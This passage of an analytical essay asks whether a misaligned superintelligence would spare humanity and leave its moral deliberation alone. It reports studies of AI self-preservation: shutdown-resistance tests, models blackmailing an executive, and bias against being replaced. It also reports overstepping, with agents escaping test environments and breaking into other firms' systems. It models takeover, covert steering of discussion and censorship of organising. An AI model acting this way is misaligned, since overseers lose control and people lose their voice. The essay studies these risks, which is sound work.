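The theorems about resources apply directly to what people live on, and only indirectly to what they think. Suppose region h contains the Swedish parliament in March 1979, about to vote on smacking, and the power station that lights the chamber. If the AI can use the electricity, and it is worth more to the AI than the resources needed to take it, then by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second theorem the AI has a reason to take it. The members could still debate by candlelight. If the AI also took the farmland,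 the water and the building, it would end the debate by destroying everything in the region, rather than by suppressing the debate itself.

Stopping the debate while leaving the region alone is a different action. If it yields no new resources, it is a null action in the model's sense, and a null action in a region the AI doesn't care about has no instrumental value. The waste argument therefore works only if the AI gains something by ending the debate, for example by making the members of parliament produce paperclips during the hours set aside for it. The second theorem would then apply, provided that the paperclips were worth more to the AI than the effort of keeping 349 politicians at work (r > c in the earlier notation). None of these theorems gives a value for r or c.

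The work on power is relevant to deliberation only where people's decisions could affect the AI's control. An AI that wants to avoid shutdown has a reason to prevent a vote to shut it down, if the vote could succeed. This would give it a reason to prevent a vote on smacking only if it could not stop decisions about itself without also stopping decisions like that one.

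## What would it cost an AI to leave people and their moral life alone?

An AI in full control that left people alone would have to go without some of the resources they use. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would do with a planet or a star, but the quantities that matter most are physical, and we can estimate them to within a few powers of ten. We can also use the estimates to separate what the AI would give up by letting people exist from what it would give up by letting them deliberate about morality.

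### Sunlight and bodies

The Sun is by far the largest source of energy near Earth. One common prediction is that a superintelligence would build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. To keep Earth as it is, the AI would have to let some of that light through. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 billion metres. It blocks light like a disc of area πr², while the Sun's light at that distance has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

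πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a person runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for 8 billion people. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output of 3.9 × 10²⁶ watts. The 800 gigawatts is a minimum, since people also need food, air and warmth. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites 180,000 terawatt-hours for the world's energy use in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. That is some 25 times what people's bodies use, but only about a nine-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

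An AI that spared Earth might have to give up more than the planet's share of sunlight, because solar collectors heat up and radiate some of that heat towards the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that with ordinary solar panels as collectors, life on Earth could survive only if the sphere were larger than Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would get warmer. A large sphere would heat Earth by 140 degrees, according to Thompson's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is could collect 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. Peters also took into account how much material the solar system has for making panels, so keeping Earth habitable would not necessarily mean giving up the other 96 percent.

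The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book explains in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that a swarm of collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap in the swarm would not stay lined up with Earth unless the AI arranged it. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' heat away from the planet. A superintelligence could probably manage both, or house people somewhere else, but one part in 2.2 billion is best read as the smallest share of the Sun's output it would give up to keep Earth sunlit.

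### A month's delay

An AI would probably need Earth before it needed the whole Sun. According to the supplement, its industry would start here, where it would have oceans to cool its computers and plenty of matter to turn into spacecraft, so sparing the planet would slow it down.

Keeping Earth habitable for people would limit how much industry an AI could run there, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or nuclear fusion. Balbi and Lingam put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. In their simple model, if waste heat rose to match that, the average surface temperature would go from about 15°C to about 70°C. Waste heat would have to double between 12 and 13 times to reach that level. At 1 percent growth a year, this would take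 nearly 900 years, which fits their conclusion that such growth could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years. If an AI's industry doubled every year, it would take less than 13 years. To keep the open air livable for people, the AI would have to move its heavy industry into space well before then.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the resulting delay in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects this delay to be the largest part of the cost, and puts it at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment as well would cost more, but probably still less than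 a billionth. The cheapest option would be to scan people's brains and run them as software, known as uploading, which might cost about a trillionth. (Greenblatt counts this as death if the person would object to it even after thinking it over.)

The physics of the expanding universe makes it possible to check how a delay turns into lost resources. As space expands, distant galaxies pass out of reach for good, even for a signal travelling at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and that this radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

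3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year move permanently out of reach. A month's delay would therefore lose a quarter of a galaxy on average, and losing a billionth of all reachable galaxies would take more than five years. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Under those assumptions, the loss would still be "well under a billionth", as Greenblatt says, even if the delay were ten times longer than the month he estimates.

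### An hour of moral thought a day

Moral deliberation would account for hardly any of this. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's share of a resting body's energy use at about 20 percent, which is about 20 of the 100 watts. If all 8 billion people spent an hour a day thinking about right and wrong, which is surely more than they do, their brains would use 160 gigawatt-hours during those hours, an average of 6.7 gigawatts over the whole day.

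But their brains would have used nearly all of that anyway. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies of the brain's energy use and concluded that goal-directed thought takes only 5 percent more energy than rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives the example of studying a bus schedule in a new city. The parts of the brain that handle vision and language work harder, but about 95 percent of the energy goes on what the brain does all the time, such as keeping track of temperature, blood sugar and breathing. An hour of moral thought a day adds about 1 watt-hour per person. For 8 billion people, this averages about 330 megawatts, roughly a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

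| What the AI would leave to people | Average power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The world's energy use in 2022 | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The energy used by 8 billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The extra energy for an hour of moral thought a day | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The AI would save those 330 megawatts only if people rested for the hour instead. If they thought about football, it would save nothing.

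Moral practice uses things besides brains, such as the halls, newsprint and milk cartons used in the Swedish campaign against smacking. If such things took 1 percent of the energy people use, which seems a generous estimate, they would need about 200 gigawatts. The sunlight that reaches Earth supplies nearly 900,000 times as much.

People's time is harder to value. Eight billion hours a day is a lot of labour, but it is worth no more to the AI than the fewest resources it would need to get the same work done another way. Those hours might be worth a lot to an AI that still relied on human workers, but could be worth next to nothing to a superintelligence with its own machines.

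The AI would have to weigh these savings against the resources needed to stop people from deliberating. A phone with a 15-watt-hour battery that lasts a day uses 15 times the 1 watt-hour a day saved per person, so an AI that monitored each person with one such device would lose energy. A permanent change to people's brains might take less energy. Over fifty years the saving comes to about 18 kilowatt-hours per person, and the AI would gain energy if the change took less than that. Premise 4 of the waste argument, that the AI would gain more by redirecting the resources than it would use to redirect them, could then be true, but the gain would be tiny.

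An AI that wanted to save the small amount of extra energy people use for moral thought could gain far more elsewhere. People's bodies use 2,400 times that amount, and Earth receives some 500 million times that amount from sunlight. If avoiding waste were its only motive, the AI would have a far stronger reason to take the resources people live on than to stop them from arguing, and taking those resources would also end the arguments. The waste argument therefore leads more naturally to destroying people than to suppressing their moral practice.

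If the AI built a Dyson sphere without thinking about people at all, they would probably die as a side effect, so keeping them alive would take some effort. But once it had secured their sunlight, food and air, they would go on deliberating unless it acted to stop them.

Suppressing people to avoid waste would make sense only if the AI had a reason to keep them alive that was not also a reason to let them think. For example, it might have agreed to keep 8 billion people alive and fed without promising them any freedom. It might then look for the way to keep its word that used the fewest resources, and quieting people would be worthwhile if it used less than it saved.

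Uploading makes this possibility more serious. A living brain uses almost as much energy at rest as when it is deliberating, but an uploaded mind can be paused and stored with some memory and very little power. If the AI wanted only to keep a record of humanity, it could save almost all the energy needed to run the uploads by never letting them think. Some commenters on Greenblatt's notes expect that an AI might keep people in this kind of stasis, although it is doubtful whether people in storage would count as living.

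### Bernard Arnault's 77 dollars

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not let people keep their sunlight merely because it would hardly notice the loss. He compares it to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who was worth about 170 billion dollars when Yudkowsky wrote. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is 77.18 dollars, which he will not send you merely because he is rich.

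Several people replied that Arnault gives large sums to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would be right. Yudkowsky uses the comparison only against the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people even from an AI that cared nothing for them. Arnault could easily spend 77 dollars on a cookie if he wanted to, but his wealth doesn't explain why he would want to. Even if he gave 77 dollars to one thing after another at random, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible gifts than that.

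A better objection is that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, not to be given it. This distinction matters a great deal between humans, since most of us think taking 77 dollars from a stranger is worse than not giving it. But an indifferent AI puts no weight on who had the sunlight first, so leaving it to people and giving it to them are the same choice for the AI. The objection therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrow point.

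The AI could take resources from Earth as well as from elsewhere, contrary to another common hope that it would just go elsewhere. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, the supplement gives the example of people, who still destroy chimpanzee habitat although they already have plenty of land. As with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's asteroid belt, the AI could do this provided that it gains more resources than it uses to take them. Earth's sunlight almost certainly meets that condition for an AI that is building collectors around the Sun anyway. The energy people use for moral thought might not, because the AI would have to collect it from 8 billion separate heads.

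### When a tiny share matters

How much a billionth matters depends on the AI's goal. A goal is proportional if twice the resources always achieve twice as much, as with making as many paperclips as possible. Other goals can be nearly satisfied, with the first resources achieving a lot and later ones less and less.

Suppose one AI values x Suns' worth of power at x, and another values it at x ÷ (x + 1), which approaches 1 as x grows. The first AI loses 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in value by letting Earth keep its sunlight, whether it has one Sun or a thousand. With more Suns, that sunlight is a smaller share of the AI's power, but it could still make just as many paperclips. The second AI loses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ with one Sun and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with a thousand, which is roughly 250,000 times less.

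This doesn't by itself make the second AI any safer. If taking the sunlight only requires spending energy, then the energy spent also loses value as the AI acquires more, and the comparison comes out as before. Being nearly satisfied changes the decision only if the AI has something besides the energy spent to weigh against the gain, such as a slight concern for people or a risk to what it already has. For example, if both AIs had a concern for Earth worth 10⁻¹², the second would take the sunlight while it had one Sun and leave it once it had a thousand, while the first would take it in both cases.

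One commenter accuses Greenblatt of overlooking the difference between a small share and a small amount. If preserving Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI loses a tiny share of the total, but that share still contains perhaps a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at 5 dollars and apples at 5 cents does not spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. This shopper buys only peaches, as long as they are always available at the same price and the shopper doesn't mind eating them every day. Greenblatt replies that by a small motivation he means one strong enough for the AI to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much those would buy. The reply is consistent, but it moves the question from how much the AI would lose to what its motives are, since a mind that cares only about the final arrangement of matter could like people slightly and still prefer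 the galaxy.

Greenblatt mentions other cases in which a small motivation wouldn't be enough, such as an impatient AI. His estimate of less than a billionth applies to an AI that values a paperclip a billion years from now as much as one today. If the AI discounts the future by just 1 percent a year, it loses about 0.08 percent of the total value by starting its project a month late. That is more than 50 million times the share of galaxies that a month's delay would put out of reach. Impatience can also protect people, as in Gallow's example of the milk, where collecting the customer's atoms would have slowed the delivery. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from a takeover whose benefits came slowly, and would be more willing to make deals.

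A race between several AIs could also make the delay matter more. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month, and one waits a month so that people can survive. It then has half its rival's capacity and may never catch up. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to share the loss, but Greenblatt worries that they might be unable to coordinate. As in Bostrom's account of competition, the race could threaten people even if none of the AIs thought people were a waste. It would threaten people's land and sunlight much more than their conversations, because leaving 330 megawatts for conversation would hardly slow an AI down.

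An AI that cared slightly about sparing people might also never get round to it. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, and Greenblatt thinks it possible, though unlikely, that a superintelligence would be too. Given such problems and his guesses about motives, he first estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, there was about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity. He later raised his estimate to perhaps 35 percent for the death of more than half.

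### An AI that has enough

An AI might be much safer if all its goals could be fully satisfied, because it could take what it needed and stop. According to the supplement, this is unlikely because most minds want more than one thing. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but she doesn't stockpile oxygen once she gets there. If she also wants to make the world a better place, there may be no point at which all her wants are satisfied. Similarly, a single goal that always benefits from more resources would be enough to keep an AI expanding, even if all its other goals needed only one power station.

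Even a modest goal can be insatiable. Suppose an AI wants only for a particular car to be red. It could use any amount of energy to recheck the colour in case it had made a mistake, and any amount of matter to build defences against someone who might one day paint the car blue. The supplement argues that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be insatiable. That seems right, but complicated goals could also include some that count against expansion, such as the dislike of change that Greenblatt mentions. He also thinks that if several AIs had power and only some of them wanted to expand quickly, expansion would go ahead unless the AIs coordinated or the others actively resisted.

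People might not survive even an AI that stopped acquiring resources once it had enough. It might need a whole solar system, and ours is the nearest. Even if it needed less, it would still begin on Earth, and without any concern for people it might not leave the planet habitable.

Yudkowsky gives two further reasons not to rely on easily satisfied AIs. The first is commercial. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training for this produces systems that don't give up easily. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, it had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, but the program had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the testers'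 setup, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the flag. This is good evidence that the model was persistent, but not that it would seek unlimited resources, because the task required only one flag.

The second reason is that an easily satisfied AI might build one that isn't. If an AI accepts any plan that is good enough by its own standards, it could accept a plan to build a second AI that pursues the same goal without limit. That might even be the easiest plan. Yudkowsky compares this to a very lazy person, whose laziest option might be to create servants who are not lazy. The second AI would then take the Sun's energy, even though the first would be satisfied with very little.

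This shows that an easily satisfied AI could choose such a plan, but not that it would. Many other plans would also be good enough, including doing nothing more, and a powerful new agent could endanger the little that the first AI wanted. Still, an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to avoid the plan for their sake.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is more hopeful about AIs that are not yet so powerful. It proposes that developers give an AI some of the unintended things it might want, such as a high score from whoever grades its work, if these take very few resources to provide and nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously. Suppose the developers give an AI 99 percent of what it could hope for, and it is 95 percent sure that they will continue. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should try to take over only if it expects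 to succeed more than about 94 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.95). Redwood Research does not expect this to be enough once AIs are vastly more powerful than people, because they might then be nearly certain of success. An AI that seized control to secure its score would need little of the Sun's energy to run the grader, but it might use far more to make sure that nobody ever changed the score.

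## Would an AI have reason to fear what people decide?

An AI that needed almost none of the resources people use might still worry about what people could do to it. People who argue about right and wrong often act on their conclusions. Workers go on strike or refuse to take part in a project, parliaments pass laws and bans, and some of these decisions could be about the AI itself.

The loss an AI can expect from people's opposition, D, is roughly a product of three things:

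D = p × s × L.

Here p is the probability that people try to stop or restrict the AI, s is the probability that they succeed if they try, and L is what the AI would lose. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) similarly distinguishes people's propensity to override an AI from their capacity to do so. Moral deliberation mainly affects p, because it changes what people want to do, while s depends more on whether they have working switches, computers and police forces. An AI could therefore reduce D by interfering with deliberation to influence what people decide, or it could leave deliberation alone and take away what people need to carry out their decisions.

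### From an open letter to three bills

Events in the United States in 2026 show how talk can lead to limits on AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. Without calling for a pause, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, since no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

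A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. So people did stop an AI project, at least for a while, without needing a new law.

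Legislation was slower. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations were asking the Senate for binding safety standards. Some states had already passed AI safety laws, and in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three of them called on the companies to agree on a common pace.

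By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills to consider, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how quickly a company's AI gains new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, the agency could ban fully automated AI research. The government would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

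An AI that wanted to keep improving itself would have reason to see such a law as a loss, though it might not think the law very likely to pass, or to work if its own abilities were growing quickly. But the incidents had made a law more likely. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Resistance by an AI can raise p, so an AI that wanted to keep p low would do better not to alarm anyone.

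### A second superintelligence

Soares gives a different reason for an AI to fear people. If they have built one superintelligence, they may be able to build another. People alone might stand no chance against the first AI, but a second superintelligence could threaten it. He thinks the first AI would probably find it easier to take people apart than to make everything it built withstand whatever they came up with next.

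This could make D much larger than R, the resources the AI gives up by leaving people in place. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would use well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. If there were a one in 500 million chance that people would build a rival that took half of those resources, the AI's expected loss would be a billionth of them, which is already more than Greenblatt's estimate. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible could therefore have good reason to worry about very small risks.

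An AI that feared people would build a rival could stop them without killing them. It could control every chip factory and computer, and assign each person a few small robots to step in if that person did anything dangerous. If this took 10 kilowatts per person, guarding 8 billion people would use 80 terawatts, which is about four times the world's energy use in 2022 but only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

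But the guards might have to work for billions of years, and someone might eventually find a way round them. Soares's argument also holds even if a rival would probably lose, as long as the guards and the remaining risk together are worse for the AI than killing people. The argument seems strong for an AI with no reason at all to keep people alive, because guarding them would keep using resources and gain it nothing.

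The threat of a rival AI is much less convincing as an argument for suppressing moral deliberation. If the AI has some reason to keep people alive, the threat gives it a reason to control their computers. Ending their moral debates wouldn't be enough, since a company might build a rival to make money without holding one. Ending them might even be counterproductive, because the employees who signed the July letter were using moral argument to press for the tools to slow the development of powerful AI, and an existing AI that feared rivals might be glad if they succeeded.

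### Eckersley's conjecture

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley proposed a more general "totalitarian convergence conjecture" in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He predicts that powerful agents with a certain kind of goal will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. His reason is a form of instrumental convergence. Whatever very specific thing an AI wants, some people, companies or governments are likely to use their power against it, so it may be rational for the AI to take that power away.

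The conjecture applies only if the AI's goal meets three conditions. The goal must be mathematically certain, so the AI always knows how to rank two outcomes. It must be monotonically increasing, meaning roughly that more of what the AI wants is always better. It must also be open-ended, so the AI never has enough. A paperclip maximiser meets all three conditions, provided it has settled what counts as a paperclip.

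Eckersley says "almost all" because someone might carefully tune a goal to include preserving every other agent, though he doubts anyone could define such a goal properly. He also thinks it is probably easy to stop an AI with a limited goal from pursuing it without limit. Bostrom worried that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips would never stop checking its count. Eckersley suggests preventing this by rounding off the AI's estimate of its chance of success, or by making each further action count slightly against its goal.

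He doesn't prove the conjecture. His theorems are about conflicts between ethical principles, and his main evidence about power is that totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. That comparison is suggestive, but the leaders of those movements wanted people to believe and behave in particular ways. What people believe matters to a paperclip maximiser only if it affects the number of paperclips.

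Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful AI with an uncertain goal will leave other agents their power unless they are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. But people who were likely to build a rival superintelligence would threaten almost any objective, so even an AI uncertain about its goal might disempower them.

An AI's uncertainty about its goal would protect people only if they could help resolve it. An AI that is unsure whether staples count as paperclips learns nothing from a vote on smacking children. Clark makes the related point that an AI has reason to value human oversight if it expects people to catch errors in how it understands or pursues its goal. An AI at an early stage might well expect its engineers to do this, but a superintelligence with a settled goal might not expect anyone to.

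Even if Eckersley is right about disempowerment, the AI might not suppress moral practice. It could take control of the army, the power stations and the courts and still let people argue about whether it should have done so.

### When would silencing people be worthwhile?

Let d be the part of D that comes from deliberation, c the cost of suppressing deliberation, and q the probability that the attempt works. In Clark's account, no such attempt can be worthwhile once d falls below c ÷ q. The real threshold is higher, because a failed attempt may provoke people and raise the expected loss to some larger amount, d′. If a successful attempt removes the whole loss, the AI gains on average

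q × d − (1 − q) × (d′ − d) − c.

The table gives invented numbers for three stages in an AI's rise. In this example, L is 100, c is 1, all opposition comes from deliberation, and a failed attempt makes people certain to act against the AI.

| Stage | Chance people act (p) | Chance they succeed (s) | Expected loss (d) | Chance suppression works (q) | Average gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
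| The AI is weak | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 | −77.5 |
| The AI is strong but lacks full control | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.9 | 7 |
| The AI has full control | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 1 | −1 (rounded) |

The danger that an AI will try to silence people is greatest when they could still stop it and it has a good chance of preventing them from deciding to. A weak AI has a lot to fear from people, but trying to silence them would be reckless. An AI in full control could silence them easily, but it has almost nothing to fear from them.

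It is hard to rescue the waste argument by adding fear to it. The argument requires the AI to have something close to full control, but the more control the AI has, the less it needs to worry about what people decide.

Even full control would not guarantee toleration, because suppressing people would probably also get easier as the AI grew stronger. If c fell to 0.001 in the last row, the AI would gain 0.002 by suppressing them. The AI's choice depends on whether c falls faster than the loss it expects from people's decisions, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Clark similarly concludes that the incentive to manage people's power over an AI is weakest where the AI has already reduced the chance that they will use it. He warns that this compares separate situations and doesn't model how an AI and its overseers would respond to each other over time.

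An AI that suppressed moral deliberation while it was still vulnerable might have no reason to allow it again later. An indifferent AI would lift restrictions that took continual effort to maintain, but it would gain nothing by reversing a permanent change to people's brains.

### The posts that Chinese censors leave up

Governments that fear their citizens face a similar choice about how much to suppress. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could reach them, and then checked which ones disappeared. The censors removed about 13 percent of the posts, which covered 85 topics.

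Censors concentrated on posts connected with collective action, such as protests, and removed those that supported the government as well as those that opposed it. They were no more likely to remove posts that harshly criticised the state, its leaders or its policies than other posts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt, and the censors removed many posts about it. Large numbers of people were acting together without the government's direction, even though the salt buyers weren't criticising anyone.

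Since that study could only observe what other people had written, King, Pan and Roberts followed it with an experiment, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted about 1,200 posts, choosing at random which texts to send where. Some posts supported the government and others criticised it, and only some concerned events involving collective action. They also set up their own social media site in China and installed the censorship software that existing sites used. As in the earlier study, a link to collective action made censorship more likely, but criticism of the government did not.

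An AI could adopt the same policy, removing plans for a strike against its data centres but ignoring essays that call it a tyrant. The mother in Astrid Lindgren's story, who changed her mind in private, would have nothing to fear from this policy. The campaigners who organised meetings and lobbied parliament might be less safe, because organising is what the Chinese censors look for. Selective suppression could leave people's private moral thought intact while weakening their ability to act together to change laws and institutions.

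Even then, the AI would have no obvious reason to stop a campaign about smacking. Chinese officials may worry that people who organise over one issue will later organise over another, and an AI might too. But if it controlled the power stations and the police, a large, well-organised movement could do it little harm. The censors also removed criticism of themselves, though they tolerated other criticism. An AI that let people debate everything except its own controls would tolerate most moral practice, though perhaps not the part people cared about most.

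China is a limited guide. Its government depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, so it can't simply get rid of them. Their complaints also help the leadership find out which local officials are corrupt or unpopular. A superintelligence might need neither the labour nor the information. It would also have far greater powers of surveillance, which could lead to more suppression or less. It could silence everyone, or it could wait and act only against the few people who had begun to do something dangerous. The two studies also cover only a few years of censorship on social media, and they don't include arrests or the posts that people were too frightened to write.

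### What suppression would cost the AI

Monitoring everyone's moral thought would be much harder than guarding dangerous equipment. Advanced chip factories are few and large, and they use a lot of power. Moral deliberation happens in kitchens, on walks, and often in one person's head. It also has no clear boundary, since a conversation about whether to forgive a brother uses the same words and ideas as one about whether to obey an AI. To stop every conversation of the second kind, an AI would have to interrupt many of the first kind or change how people think.

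Silencing people would also make enemies. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, but Axios reported that after the July break-ins he said it might be necessary to pace development so that society had time to adjust. The agents in those break-ins had only been trying to raise a test score. An AI that openly shut down newspapers or parliaments would alarm far more people, including many who had been working for it or were willing to bargain instead of fight. It might avoid this by acting secretly, for example by covertly steering discussions, but only until someone found out.

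The drawbacks of suppression are greatest while the AI still depends on people and has rivals who might take their side. They would be much smaller if the AI had full control, but it would also have much less need for suppression.

### When people get in the way of present systems

Researchers have tested how present AI systems behave when a human decision would stop them from finishing a task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews the best-known experiments, which were run by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. In 2025 Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. In October, Palisade repeated the test with stronger instructions that put shutdown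 above everything else. Resistance fell but did not disappear in most of the models, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time.

A Google DeepMind team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar but stricter test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted any response except immediate compliance as a failure. With no advance warning, the model complied in only 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When the team told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 percent. When the team also made clear that allowing a shutdown mattered more than finishing the maths, it complied every time, even if it was told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

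BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication by a participant in a one-week project. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's. This supports the view that wording matters a great deal, although zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The Google DeepMind team also tried Palisade's strengthened instructions and found them less effective than its own, which may explain why Palisade kept seeing resistance.

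In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that the models had behaved just as instrumental convergence predicts, because they resisted when shutdown would stop them from finishing a task. Clear instructions might prevent this in one situation without changing the reasoning behind it. One of the investigators replied that this was only a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, tied to the task at hand, and that the experiment provided little evidence of a general tendency to seek survival.

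The investigator seems to be right about what the experiment can establish. But the narrow kind is all that Omohundro's argument needs, and it would be enough to make an indifferent AI worry about human decisions. The experiments cannot show whether present models have any such goal of their own. The researchers supplied the task, and their clear instructions were enough to change how the models behaved.

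An Anthropic experiment from 2025, which Chin also reviews, bears more directly on whether an AI would interfere with what people decide. The company put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an imaginary firm. In one version, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and contained a damaging secret about him. Several models tried to blackmail him into changing his mind. Anthropic had deliberately closed off less harmful options, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Later training reduced the blackmail rate in one of its tests from 65 to 19 percent, and more recent Claude models have blackmail rates at or near zero on the original version.

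Models also differ widely in tests. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement. The rate at which models rejected the change as the existing system but recommended it as the replacement ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40 percent. Random answers would produce a rate of 25 percent, but they would equally often favor the change as the existing system and reject it as the replacement, and that pattern was extremely rare.

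Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards self-preservation. It could equally be a bias towards whichever role the researchers assigned, since the models defended the replacement as readily as the existing system. Asking a model to reason longer usually reduced the bias. One version of Qwen3 scored 76.6 percent, while a version trained to reason before answering scored 33.2 percent. If the bias came from a hidden goal of surviving, one might expect more reasoning to make the model better at pursuing that goal.

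Migliarini and colleagues also found that models from the same developer varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat showed the bias in 20.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.2-Chat in 61.3 percent. The rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers build and train each model. Instrumental convergence might explain why many systems would resist replacement, but it doesn't predict which ones will.

AI systems have also gone past limits on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case: Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the effects were minimal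 and considered these cases much less serious than four earlier ones in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers those four cases. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. Claude had no comparable opportunity in most of the transcripts, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the setup had connected it. An AI that believes it is attacking an imaginary company may be following its instructions, and its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat one it believed was real.

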